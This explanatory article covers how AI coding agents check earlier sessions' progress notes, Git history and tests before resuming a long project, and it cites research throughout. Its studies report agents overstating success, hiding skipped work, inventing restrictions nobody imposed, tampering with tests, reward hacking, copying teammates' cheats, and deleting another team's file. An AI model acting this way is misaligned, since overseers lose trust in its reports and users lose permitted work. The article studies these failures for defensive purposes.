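# How AI agents check inherited work before resuming from written progress notes

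## What a resuming agent inherits and how its notes go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands, edit code and act on outside systems, step after step, until it finishes a task or someone stops it. Companies now give agents jobs that take hours or days, such as building a web application from a written plan. An agent often does such a job over several separate sessions, and in each new session it has only the notes, files and logs from earlier ones to tell it what happened. These records are sometimes wrong, and an agent that trusts them may build on a feature that never worked or keep avoiding something that has long been safe. Checking the records first can prevent this, but no agent has time to check everything, so it helps to know what a new session receives and how the records tend to fail.

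### Why the work comes in sessions

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions, the model's own reasoning, every file it opens and every line a command prints all take up space in the window. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) describes a research agent that has to read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or some 329,000 tokens in total. Problems can also start before the window is full, because models recall details less accurately as the text in it grows, an effect researchers call context rot.

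A session is one continuous run of an agent. It ends when software clears the context, the agent crashes or someone stops it. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post, quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

The harness is the software and instructions around the model. A model by itself only produces text. When that text requests a command, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. A harness also starts sessions, stores files and determines what happens when the context window fills up.

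When the context window fills up, one option is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far, the harness drops most of the original, and the same agent continues from the summary. The alternative is a context reset, in which the harness clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent with a handoff document. An engineer at Anthropic who built harnesses of both kinds writes that compaction preserves continuity but does not give the agent a clean slate. This was a problem with the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish its work as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Resets fixed this "context anxiety", but the handoff document had to contain enough for the next agent to continue the work. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not rush in this way, and the engineer dropped the resets.

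Newer models therefore need fewer deliberate resets. Crashes and interruptions still end sessions, though, and compaction does not remove the problem of trust, since a summary is also an agent's account of its own work. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports experiments in which the agent that continued after compaction received only its standing instructions and the summary. The harness did not repeat the user's request, so the agent knew its task only from the summary.

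### What the next session receives

Progress notes are text that an agent writes for later sessions about what is done, what is left and what to avoid. A completion claim is a statement in those notes that something is finished, works or has passed its tests. The inherited state is everything a new session receives from earlier ones, including notes, files, logs, running processes and effects on outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, takes a similarly broad view. It includes lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials and commitments that may exist nowhere in the agent's memory, such as a partially completed purchase.

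A new session can ignore the notes and read the project instead, but *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that this takes more work. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent (the predecessor) at 181 points across 75 software-repair tasks, froze the files each time, and had three models (the successors) resume the work with or without an account of what the predecessor had done. Successors with an account took 20–59% fewer steps at the median and used 42–63% fewer input tokens. They also solved somewhat more tasks, but that gain was smaller and varied between models. The prompts told successors to treat the account as historical evidence and to inspect the project before relying on it, so notes can evidently help an agent even when it is told to check them.

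### An invented project with four errors

Imagine a web application for booking meeting rooms, with 40 planned features. Eleven sessions have worked on it. The notes that await session 12 list 31 features as done, and they contain four errors:

| Error | What the notes contain | How things stand |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Refunds work" | The refund button only displays a success message. No money moves. |
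| B | "All tests pass" | They did pass, but a later commit (a saved change to the code) broke login. |
| C | "Never use calendar provider B, it drops events" | It did drop events, but the provider has since fixed this. |
| D | Nothing | A database migration, a change to the structure of the stored data, stopped halfway. |

These errors are of three kinds, each with its own causes. Error A was false when the agent wrote it. Errors B and C were true when written but are now out of date. In error D, the notes omit something that happened.

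### Claims that were false when written

The best evidence on false claims comes from the reports that coding agents give developers after a piece of work, which are similar to progress notes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with agents in their own projects. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each where they could, which gave 467. They excluded 16 that were not work reports and another 16 whose status they could not settle, leaving 435. One author then compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second author verified the labels.

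A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported its full scope, under the conditions and for the version of the work that it described. It counted as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or a specific assertion in it went beyond what the records establish. A missing test was not enough to make a claim unfaithful. If the records were not enough to decide either way, the claim stayed unresolved.

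By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

The 37% is the share of reports with at least one false claim, so a report with one false claim out of six counts the same as a report with six. It does not mean that 37% of the 31 features recorded as finished in the booking app, eleven or twelve of them, are unfinished. The rate per claim is lower, at roughly one unfaithful claim in five, worked out from the precision and recall of an automatic detector that Yang and colleagues tested on 2,356 of the claims. SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and Yang and colleagues offer the 37% as a description of their 435 reports, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

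To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the same researchers turned to a different set of cases. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. From the episodes that concerned an agent's account of its own work, Yang and colleagues kept claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. They could classify 339 of these, in four categories:

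- Overstated task success accounts for 235 claims, or 69.3%. The agent announces that something is complete or works when the records do not establish it.
- Misreported observations make up 13.3%. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added four and the total was ten.
- Faulty technical explanations make up 12.4%. An agent blamed one component for a silent audio player without any observation that singled it out.
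- Misattributed evidence makes up 8.3%. An agent described a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy", but the health check belonged to the previous version.

Some claims fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The 69.3% is a share of disputed claims and may not hold for false claims in general, because developers are more likely to notice and dispute a claim about a button that doesn't work than one that gives a wrong count.

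Error A is a typical case of overstated success. In 56 of the 339 claims, the agent completed a real step and took it as proof of a further effect that did not follow. For example, after a developer reported missing database tables, the agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and said the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine was discarding every instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment. The edit and the refund button in the booking app are both real, and a quick look at the code would find them.

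An agent's notes can be wrong without any intent to deceive. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer can see that it is mediocre.

An agent can also get rules wrong when it first writes them in its notes. Chu gave small open models tasks with an exact list of permissions and looked for summaries that contradicted the list. In one case, an agent's request to publish to the wrong place was refused. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing generally required approval, though the list allowed publishing to the right place without it. The agent that resumed from this summary asked for confirmation in all four reruns. After Chu rewrote the passage to give the true permission, it didn't ask in any rerun. Such invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of summaries from one model and 2.4% from another. The true rates may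 be higher, since the AI models that confirmed the cases saw only summaries that a simple filter had flagged.

### Claims that have gone stale

A claim's wording doesn't show whether it was false when written or became false later. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which also uses SWE-chat, describes a session that ended with the false claim "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. In the booking app, an agent wrote the same sentence after running the tests and seeing them pass, but a later commit made it false.

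*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines staleness by separating a stored belief, the source record it came from and the record that is current now. The belief is stale when the current record withdraws its content, even though the link to the original source is still correct. In error C, if session 12 traces the warning about calendar provider B back to its origin, it will find a log in which events really did vanish, and the warning will look sound. The repair took place outside the project, so the project's files may not have changed, and only the provider's present behaviour can show that the warning is out of date.

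*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents treat outdated instruction files. Coding agents read these files at the start of every session to learn how to build and test a project. An earlier survey cited in the paper flagged possibly outdated references to code in 23.0% of 356 projects. The researchers took three real stale instructions and asked two models to fix bugs in the affected projects.

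One of the instructions was a test command that named a folder that had since moved. Agents ran it in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the system reported success because the agents had passed the output through a second program. Another stale instruction pointed to a code location that the tasks never required, and no agent followed it. The harm a stale line does depends heavily on whether the task requires using it, so error C won't affect the booking app until someone needs that calendar provider. The agents in the experiment still fixed the bugs in nearly every run, but none corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same stale instructions.

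### Events the notes leave out

Progress notes omit most of what happened. Across 5,115 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the median session had 59 actions and the median final report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. They point out that a report covering everything would be as long as the log. An omission is a fault when the missing fact would have changed what the next session does.

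Agents often fail to disclose that they skipped part of their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though reading one line of a file counted as looking at it. The agent falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only about a fifth. The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned coverage in some form, but claimed to have covered everything in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6, from xAI, made that claim in under 10% of its incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in 66%. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss most of Grok's misleading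 reviews.

Error D has a simpler cause. If an agent writes its notes at the end of a session, an interrupted session may leave none. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams rehearse this by stopping an agent after an outside action has succeeded but before the agent has recorded it. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran small open models on test databases full of hazards. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent caused damage, it left no usable account, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report. Larger models with higher limits may do better.

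The database does not always undo an interrupted change either. PostgreSQL and SQLite can undo a change to the structure of their tables if it belongs to an unfinished transaction, a group of steps that should succeed or fail together. MySQL makes each such change permanent immediately, and Kaya and colleagues confirmed that rolling back afterwards does not restore a deleted table. The booking app's database can therefore stay half-converted until someone notices. Session 12 can test the sentences behind errors A, B and C, but to find the migration it has to examine the database or a log that another program kept.

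## Comparing the notes with the project as it stands

An agent can begin a new session by comparing the notes with the project, which takes only a few commands and changes nothing. It checks where it is and what it may do, reads the notes and the project's history, and lists any discrepancies between them. This is fairly easy in coding projects because most use Git, a program that stores every commit with its date, author and a short message, and can show which lines changed between any two commits.

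### Anthropic's opening sequence

The first widely copied version of this routine comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). Anthropic had Claude models build web applications over many sessions, including a copy of claude.ai, its chat site, and the agents kept failing in two ways. Some tried to build the whole application at once, ran out of context partway through and left a half-built, undocumented feature, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent would see that much of the application already existed and declare the job done.

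Anthropic's remedy was to use one opening prompt for the first session and another for all the rest. In the first session, an "initializer agent" writes a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the application, and makes the first commit. In each later session, a "coding agent" builds one feature, tests it, commits the work with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file. The two agents are otherwise identical, with the same system prompt, tools and harness.

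The feature list for the claude.ai copy had over 200 entries, each with a description, the steps a user would take to try the feature, and a field called `passes`, which started as false. Coding agents may change only that field, and the prompt strongly warns them against deleting or editing tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured format that programs can read, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than a file in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, points out in its summary of a 2026 talk on the method that JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits.

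A coding agent then opens its session in this order:

1. It prints the name of the directory it is working in, since it may edit files only there.
2. It reads the progress file and the log of recent commits.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that is still unfinished.
4. It starts the application and runs a basic test of it before writing any new code.

Others have adopted the routine almost unchanged. walkinglabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow*, a public template, has nine steps and uses nearly the same file names. It adds that a session should work on a single feature until it has verified the feature or found it blocked. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the wider developer community had converged on similar insights.

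Anthropic designed the sequence to orient an agent quickly, and it works less well as a check on earlier work. The agent reads the feature list to find something unfinished, so it looks for entries where `passes` is false and can miss features wrongly marked as true. In the booking app, the agent in session 12 would choose one of the nine remaining features and might never look at the 31 already recorded as done. Those entries deserve some suspicion because Anthropic also found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. The post gives no figures on how often the opening steps caught a mistake, so the case for them rests on the company's experience and on how little effort they take.

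Newer models may not need the steps spelled out. Anthropic has since warned that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions need frequent questioning. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But those evaluations measure how well the agent codes, so they don't show whether an agent with fewer instructions still compares inherited notes with the project before trusting them.

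### What to add to the sequence

A session that wants to check the notes, and not just read them, needs a few more facts than Anthropic's steps collect.

The notes may not match the project because the new session has started on a different branch. Git lets a project keep several branches, which are parallel lines of commits, and the same directory can hold any of them. If session 11 wrote its notes on a branch for a new payment page and session 12 starts on the main branch, finished features will seem to be missing. The local copy can also be behind the shared one that other developers use. Git can count how many commits one is behind the other, but it compares against the shared version as it last downloaded it. A session that doesn't download the latest commits first may therefore see "up to date" based on information that is weeks old. An agent that reviews an outdated copy will report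 faults that somebody has already fixed.

The agent should check its tools and permissions next. If earlier sessions tested the booking app through a browser and session 12 has no browser tool, it can't repeat their tests, and it is better to learn this at the start. It should take its permissions from the harness's current settings rather than from the notes, because agents sometimes write down restrictions that nobody imposed, as in Chu's experiments, and someone may have changed the settings since.

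The Git history deserves a closer reading than it gets in the sample session in Anthropic's post, where the agent requests one line for each of the last 20 commits and sees little beyond their titles. An agent wrote those titles too, so a commit called "Fix refunds" is another claim that the work is done. The dates and lists of changed files are better evidence because Git records them itself. The dates come from the computer's clock, which can be wrong, but an agent has little reason to alter it. When a title matters, the agent can open the commit and read what changed.

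Finally, if a session stops halfway through an edit, the uncommitted changes don't appear in the commit log, but the altered files are still in the directory, and Git can list them with one command. This is the quickest way to find the half-built features that troubled Anthropic's agents, though Git leaves out files the project is configured to ignore, which often include local settings and databases.

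### Why not ignore the notes?

The Handoff Debt experiment by KC and Budathoki found that a session has to do more work if it skips the notes because they might be wrong and relies on the files alone. The experiment also shows in detail what the session loses by skipping them.

The 75 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software, each with tests that the agent never sees. They were among the longer tasks in the collection, rated at 15 minutes to four hours of work. A predecessor running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B began each task. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. The first two rules gave 75 interruption points each, and the third gave 31 because not every run failed a test, for a total of 181.

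At each point a successor received the same frozen files and the original task. The four conditions differed in what else it received: nothing, the raw log of everything the predecessor had done, a free-text summary, or structured notes with fixed fields, such as which files had changed, what evidence the predecessor had seen and what was still uncertain. The successor was one of three open models (Qwen again, Google's Gemma 4 or Mistral's Devstral Small 2), and there were 2,172 runs in total. The table gives the median number of steps, counting each model action and each tool response as one step, and the share of runs that solved the problem.

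| The successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 49 steps, 42.5% solved | 175 steps, 34.3% solved |
| Files and raw log | 41 steps, 52.5% solved | 21 steps, 49.2% solved | 73 steps, 49.2% solved |
| Files and summary | 53 steps, 51.4% solved | 33 steps, 44.2% solved | 123 steps, 43.6% solved |
| Files and structured notes | 55 steps, 50.8% solved | 39 steps, 43.6% solved | 125 steps, 44.8% solved |

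The raw log saved the most steps for every model, but it made the first prompt about twelve times as long (a median of 87,000 characters, against 7,200). A model rereads its whole context at each call, so a long prompt followed by few calls can use fewer tokens in total than a short prompt followed by many. But a log from eleven sessions would not fit in a context window, so notes are the realistic choice for the booking app.

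With either kind of notes, Devstral solved 9 to 11 percentage points more of the problems than with files only. The gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance. With structured notes, Qwen solved 15 tasks that it failed with files only, but failed 7 that it solved with files only.

One breakdown is directly relevant to session 12's choice. At 61 of the 181 points, the predecessor's work was already correct and the successor only had to keep it that way. When Devstral had only the files, it did so in 77.0% of cases and spoiled the work in the rest. When it also had an account of the earlier work, it succeeded in 93.4% to 98.4% of cases. Anthropic's agents made the opposite mistake when they saw existing code and concluded that the whole project was finished. In both cases the agent had to infer the state of the work from files, which don't record why somebody wrote them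 or whether anyone tried them out.

The savings also appeared in two further tests. KC and Budathoki repeated the Qwen runs three times at 40 of the points, and the median number of steps again fell by 43% to 59%. They also let each of the three models act as predecessor, which gave 510 interruption points and 6,120 runs. The raw log reduced the steps in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor.

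These results don't show how agents cope with false notes, because none of the notes in the experiment was deliberately false. The notes were also probably more accurate than most. A model wrote them after the interruption with access to the full event log, and in the structured version a program filled in several fields directly from the records. The files were frozen, so the notes couldn't go out of date. The booking app's notes, by contrast, come from agents describing their own work over eleven sessions. If around one claim in five were false, as in the work reports that Yang and colleagues studied, agents would lose some of the savings to checking claims and following false ones, and the experiment doesn't show how much would be left. It also doesn't count the work of writing the notes.

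Some results hint at what false notes might do. When KC and Budathoki read individual runs, they found successors that trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and continued down an unproductive path without looking at the files again. On the 110 unfinished tasks, Gemma did slightly worse with notes (15.5% or 16.4% solved) than without them (17.3%), a difference of only one or two tasks. Every successor had read an instruction to verify important claims, so the instruction evidently doesn't always work. KC and Budathoki didn't run a group without it, so we can't say how much it helped.

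For session 12, I would use the notes to learn where things are, what earlier sessions tried and which command runs the tests, but I would treat them as weak evidence that something works. Even those first details can be wrong without any obvious sign, as the outdated test command was in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues.

### Listing what differs

After reading the notes and the history, the session can compare the notes with the project in two directions. In the first, it takes each claim in the notes and looks in the project for something that should exist if the claim is true, such as a file, a page, a test or a branch. This catches features that exist only in the notes, but it doesn't catch error A, because the refund button exists.

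The session can find what the notes omit only by starting from the project and looking for uncommitted edits, unfamiliar files, and commits newer than the last progress entry. This check may find the script for the migration in error D, if a session committed the script before running it. But the script doesn't show whether the database finished the change, so from this comparison session 12 can only add the database to its list of things to examine.

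A harness can do part of this work without a model. In the structured notes that KC and Budathoki used, a program recorded the changed source files, the last test command and the outcome of any test that ran after the latest source change. The outcome field is especially useful because it is blank whenever the code has changed since the last test.

### How old a note is, and what has changed since

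A session can judge whether a note has gone stale by its age or by the changes made since an agent wrote it. Age is simpler to check because the session needs only a date and a limit, such as treating everything older than a month as doubtful. But a description of code goes out of date only when the code changes. With a one-month limit, the session would doubt a year-old description of the booking app's files even if nobody had touched the app since. It would also trust an hour-old description of the login page that might be wrong because another agent had just rewritten the page.

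For claims about the code, then, the changes are the better guide. The session finds the commit that the claim refers to and uses Git to list everything that came after it. The number of later commits is less important than which files changed and whether the claim depends on them. For a claim about login, one edit to the login code matters more than a hundred corrections to the help pages.

The hard part is deciding what a claim depends on. A change to settings shared by the whole application can make the claim "refunds work" false without touching a single payment file, so an agent that checks only the payment code will miss it. But if the agent treats every commit as a reason for doubt, it will doubt every claim in a busy project.

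The test also covers only what Git records, so it can't settle error C, the warning about calendar provider B. The warning's age is some help here, because the longer ago a session saw the service drop events, the more time the provider has had to fix the problem. But age is only a reason to try the service again before anyone relies on the warning.

The comparison helps catch Error B. Suppose that session 9 wrote "All tests pass" and that the history contains nine commits since then. Most of them change wording and colours, but the second, titled "Tidy up settings", also changes a file that controls how the app keeps users logged in. No later entry in the notes mentions a test run. Session 12 can now tell that session 9's sentence describes an older version of the app, and that the login code is the main concern.

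A session that followed the walkinglabs template would look at the last five commits and miss the settings change, which is the eighth from the end. A session that looked at 20 commits, as Anthropic's sample session does, would see the change's title, but the title sounds harmless. It is safer to start from the commit where the tests last ran and read forward, however many commits that takes.

That requires knowing which commit it was. An evidence record would name it, but the booking app's notes contain only the sentence "All tests pass." If the notes file is itself in Git, the agent can look up which commit added the sentence, but the date of that commit may not be the date of the test. An agent that rewrites the notes may copy the sentence from the old version, which makes the claim look more recent than it is.

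Even if there were no later commits, the claim could be wrong. The agent that wrote the notes may never have run the tests, as in the session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, or the app may depend on an outside service that has changed. On the other hand, the settings change might be as harmless as its title suggests. So far the agent in session 12 has good reason to suspect a problem with login, but it has to run the app to find out whether login still works.

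## Rerunning smoke and end-to-end tests before new work

In session 12, the agent had reason to suspect from the Git history that a settings change had broken login in the booking app. To find out, it had to start the app and log in. A smoke test is a short check that a system's main functions start and respond, and an end-to-end test uses the whole running system as a user would. The check at the start of a session is often both, since it consists of one or two user actions on the running app.

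### Starting the app and trying a core action

In Anthropic's copy of claude.ai, every coding session opened a chat, sent a message and checked that a reply came back before starting a new feature. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a case study of the method, explains that this keeps an existing fault from getting worse as new features are added. Without this test, an agent that adds a search page when chat is already broken may look for the fault in its new code.

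The procedure has five steps:

1. Start the system from a script, such as the one that Anthropic's first session writes. The agent should first stop any copy of the app that an earlier session left running, or it may test old code by mistake.
2. Wait for a health signal. Many web servers have an address that returns a short "OK" once the server is ready. The agent requests it every second or so, up to a time limit, because a test of a half-started server fails for no useful reason.
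3. Carry out one or two core user actions, such as logging in and booking a room.
4. Record the result as the baseline, with the commit, the actions and what happened. If a test already failed before the session's first edit, that edit can't be the cause.
5. Add nothing until the baseline passes. The startup template from walkinglabs has the same rule.

*coding_prompt.template.md* (Swanson, 2026), a public prompt template for coding agents, requires the agent to retest one or two of the most central features that the feature list marks as passing before starting new work. A tool can supply up to three more at random. If the agent finds any fault, even white text on a white background, it must mark that feature as failing and fix it before going on.

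Anthropic's training course page *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises teams to wrap their tests in a single command that returns an error code on failure, and to write down what healthy output looks like. With an example of healthy output, the agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied might have noticed that their outdated command found no tests.

In the booking app, the server starts and the health signal arrives. The agent opens the login page and enters a test account's password, but the app sends the agent back to the login page. "All tests pass" is therefore false for the current version, which confirms error B. The health signal did not reveal the problem because it only shows that the server answers.

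### From the build to the browser

A login test covers only one action, and a project usually has other checks, ranging from fast and narrow to slow and broad. The times below are rough values for a small web application.

| Check | What runs | What it could catch in the booking app | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Tools turn the source code into a runnable program | A page that depends on a deleted file | Seconds to minutes |
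| Unit tests | Single functions, each in isolation | A wrong price for a 90-minute booking | Milliseconds each |
| Integration tests | Several parts together, often with a database | A booking that the app accepts but never saves | Up to a few seconds each |
| Browser tests | The whole app, through its pages | A "Book" button that does nothing | Seconds to minutes each |

The broader tests find faults in how the parts work together. Suppose the settings change made logins expire immediately. A unit test of the password check would still pass because that code works. If the agent sent the password directly to the server with curl, a command-line program for web requests, the server would also reply that the login succeeded. The fault would appear only when the user opened the next page.

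According to ZenML, Claude ran unit tests or curl commands in Anthropic's experiments but did not recognise that a feature failed for a user. Anthropic then gave it a browser control tool, told it to test as a human would, and reported a dramatic improvement. Anthropic didn't publish figures for the improvement or for how much of each session went into setup and testing.

An agent can run a browser test by replaying a script of fixed clicks or by controlling the browser itself. Replaying a script takes little compute. Controlling the browser takes a model call for almost every click and fills the context window with screenshots, but it lets the agent notice problems the script doesn't check for, such as an unreadable page. For the opening check, it makes sense to start with one of the broadest tests, because if a user can log in and book a room, the build and the server must be working too.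 Narrower tests are more useful after a failure, when the agent has to find out which part is at fault.

### The full test suite, first or last

Some developers go further and have the agent run every test at the start. Simon Willison's *First run the tests* recommends opening each session on an existing project with that instruction. The agent then has to find out how to run the tests, so it will probably run them again after making changes. The number of tests also gives it a rough idea of the project's size. Willison describes this as a working practice and reports no measurements.

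*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. The system is a set of additions to Claude Code that prompts the agent to record its findings, searches for other files that a change may affect, and sometimes starts a separate session to look for overlooked evidence. Its instructions tell the agent to run focused tests as it works, save the full suite for the end and run it at most once. Nothing enforces these instructions, so the agent can still run the full suite again.

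In one experiment, Zou and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 under three harnesses on 37 series of bugs from ChainSWE. In each series, the agent fixes related bugs in one project. They counted regressions, meaning tests that passed before the agent's changes and failed after them.

| Harness | Bugs fixed | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 35.1% | 16 |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 |
| LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work among several agents | 32.5% | 47 |

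The experiment can't show whether the late test run caused the extra regressions under StateHarness. StateHarness differs from plain Claude Code in several ways, and Zou and colleagues never tried it with a different test schedule. The agent also fixed more bugs under StateHarness, so it may have changed more code. Each series ran as one continuous session, so no agent had to resume from another session's notes.

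One case from the same experiment involved sqlglot, a project that translates between dialects of the database language SQL. Claude Code and StateHarness both first fixed a bug by changing code that many dialects share. Claude Code ran the tests for the dialect in question and stopped when they passed, but its fix caused ten regressions in the final scoring. Under StateHarness, the agent also reran tests that covered the files it had changed. A test for another dialect failed, so the agent replaced the broad change with a narrower one, which caused no regressions. The agent ran the full suite twice in the process, contrary to the advice.

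This is an argument for testing beyond the immediate change, and it fits either schedule. But a session that inherits work has an extra reason to test early. If session 12 ran its first test only at the end and ten tests failed, it would have to test the old version too, to learn which failures it had caused. A short smoke test at the start, with the full suite saved for the end, avoids most of this extra work and takes little time.

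### False alarms

Flaky tests sometimes fail even though the code is fine, perhaps because a page loaded slowly or two tests used the same account at once. If an agent can't add anything until every test passes, flaky tests can delay the work for no reason.

The risk of a false failure grows quickly with the number of tests. If n tests each fail by chance with probability p, independently of the others, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 200 tests that each fail by chance once in a thousand runs, this is about 18%. If all twelve sessions of the booking project ran these tests once, the chance of at least one false failure across the project would be 91%. Browser tests depend on more things that can go wrong. If they failed by chance 1% of the time, 20 of them would carry the same 18% risk, while a smoke test of two actions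 would carry a risk of about 2%.

The usual remedy is to rerun only the failed tests and accept those that pass the second time. A false alarm then occurs only if the same test fails spuriously twice in a row. With the 200 tests above, the risk falls from 18% to about 0.02%, or one run in 5,000.

Real faults can be intermittent too. Suppose a timing error in the booking app makes one login in ten fail. A single login test will fail in 10% of sessions, but if the agent dismisses every failure that doesn't repeat when the test is rerun once, it will report the fault in only 1% of them. Repeating the failed test many times is better. In 20 further attempts, a fault that occurs one time in ten has an 88% chance of reappearing, while a chance failure that occurs one time in a thousand has only a 2% chance. The agent should also record the first failure even if it never recurs, since a later session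 may see the same one.

These calculations assume that the tests fail independently, which they often don't. A slow machine or an expired password can make 30 tests fail together, and rerunning them won't help until the cause is fixed. In session 12, login fails on every attempt, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the test account might have expired. To check, the agent makes a second copy of the project as it was just before the settings change and logs in there with the same account. Login works in the copy but fails again when the agent adds the settings change, which shows that this commit broke it.

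### Faults that a passing test misses

The login test finds error B but misses the other three errors in the notes. The simplest explanation is that it never uses the features they affect. For example, the smoke test doesn't refund a booking, so it can't reveal error A. Even a test that pressed the refund button would miss this error if it checked only for the success message.

Tests also run in an environment that differs from the live one, often on purpose. A test shouldn't charge a real card or send real email, and Swanson's template has the app print its emails to the terminal, where the agent can read them. A developer who wants to test bookings without depending on calendar provider B might use a stand-in that always answers correctly. That test would pass whether or not the real provider still drops events, so it couldn't settle error C.

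Error D is hard to find for a similar reason. Many projects create a fresh database for each test run and apply every migration from the beginning. The migration in question therefore finishes in the test database, and everything works there. The live database is still half-converted, but no test has run against it.

Browser tools can also hide problems from an agent. Anthropic's agents used Puppeteer, a program for controlling a browser, through a connection that didn't show them the browser's built-in alert windows. Features that relied on these windows consistently had more bugs, according to ZenML. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor*, the documentation for part of an agent called Hermes, explains that such a window halts the page's code until someone answers it, so an agent that can't see the window finds only that its next commands hang or return obscure errors.

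The same page describes a gap with frames, which are areas of a web page that load content from elsewhere. If the content comes from another site, the agent may see the frame but be unable to click or type in it. Card payment forms often load in such frames, so the gap could affect the booking app. Newer tools have narrowed both gaps. The Hermes component keeps track of open windows and frames, and Swanson's template lists a command for answering alerts. An agent should still check what its own browser tool can reach before it treats a passing test as evidence that payments work.

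### Tests that an earlier session weakened

An earlier session may have deleted a failing test, marked it to be skipped, or changed its expected result to match what the faulty code does. If session 10 had noticed the login failure and edited the test to expect the login page again, the test would have passed in session 12.

Nobody seems to know how often coding agents tamper with tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents, and an AI classifier labelled 45 of the 3,607 published reports (1.2%) as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and users can report only what they notice, so 1.2% is not the rate at which agents do it.

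Better measurements exist for reward hacking, the broader habit of satisfying a check without doing the work properly. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

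The cheating rates cover tampering with the scorer and crossing other boundaries. In one run, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model edits tests, but they do suggest that the agent in session 12 should check inherited tests more carefully if a model with a high rate worked on the project before.

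A successor may also copy cheats it finds in the inherited work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. These agents worked in teams, while the booking app's sessions run one after another, but a weakened test in the project's files is a similar example.

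The notes that session 12 inherits may also fail to mention a weakened test. In experiments by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when researchers asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. It is safer to use Git to list every change to the test files since the last trustworthy run, and to compare how many tests ran then and now. Some of those changes will be legitimate, because a test has to change when the feature it covers changes.

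The simplest protection is a written rule, like the warning against editing tests in Anthropic's prompt. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that strict instructions cut cheating on a set of cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still cheated under the harshest wording.

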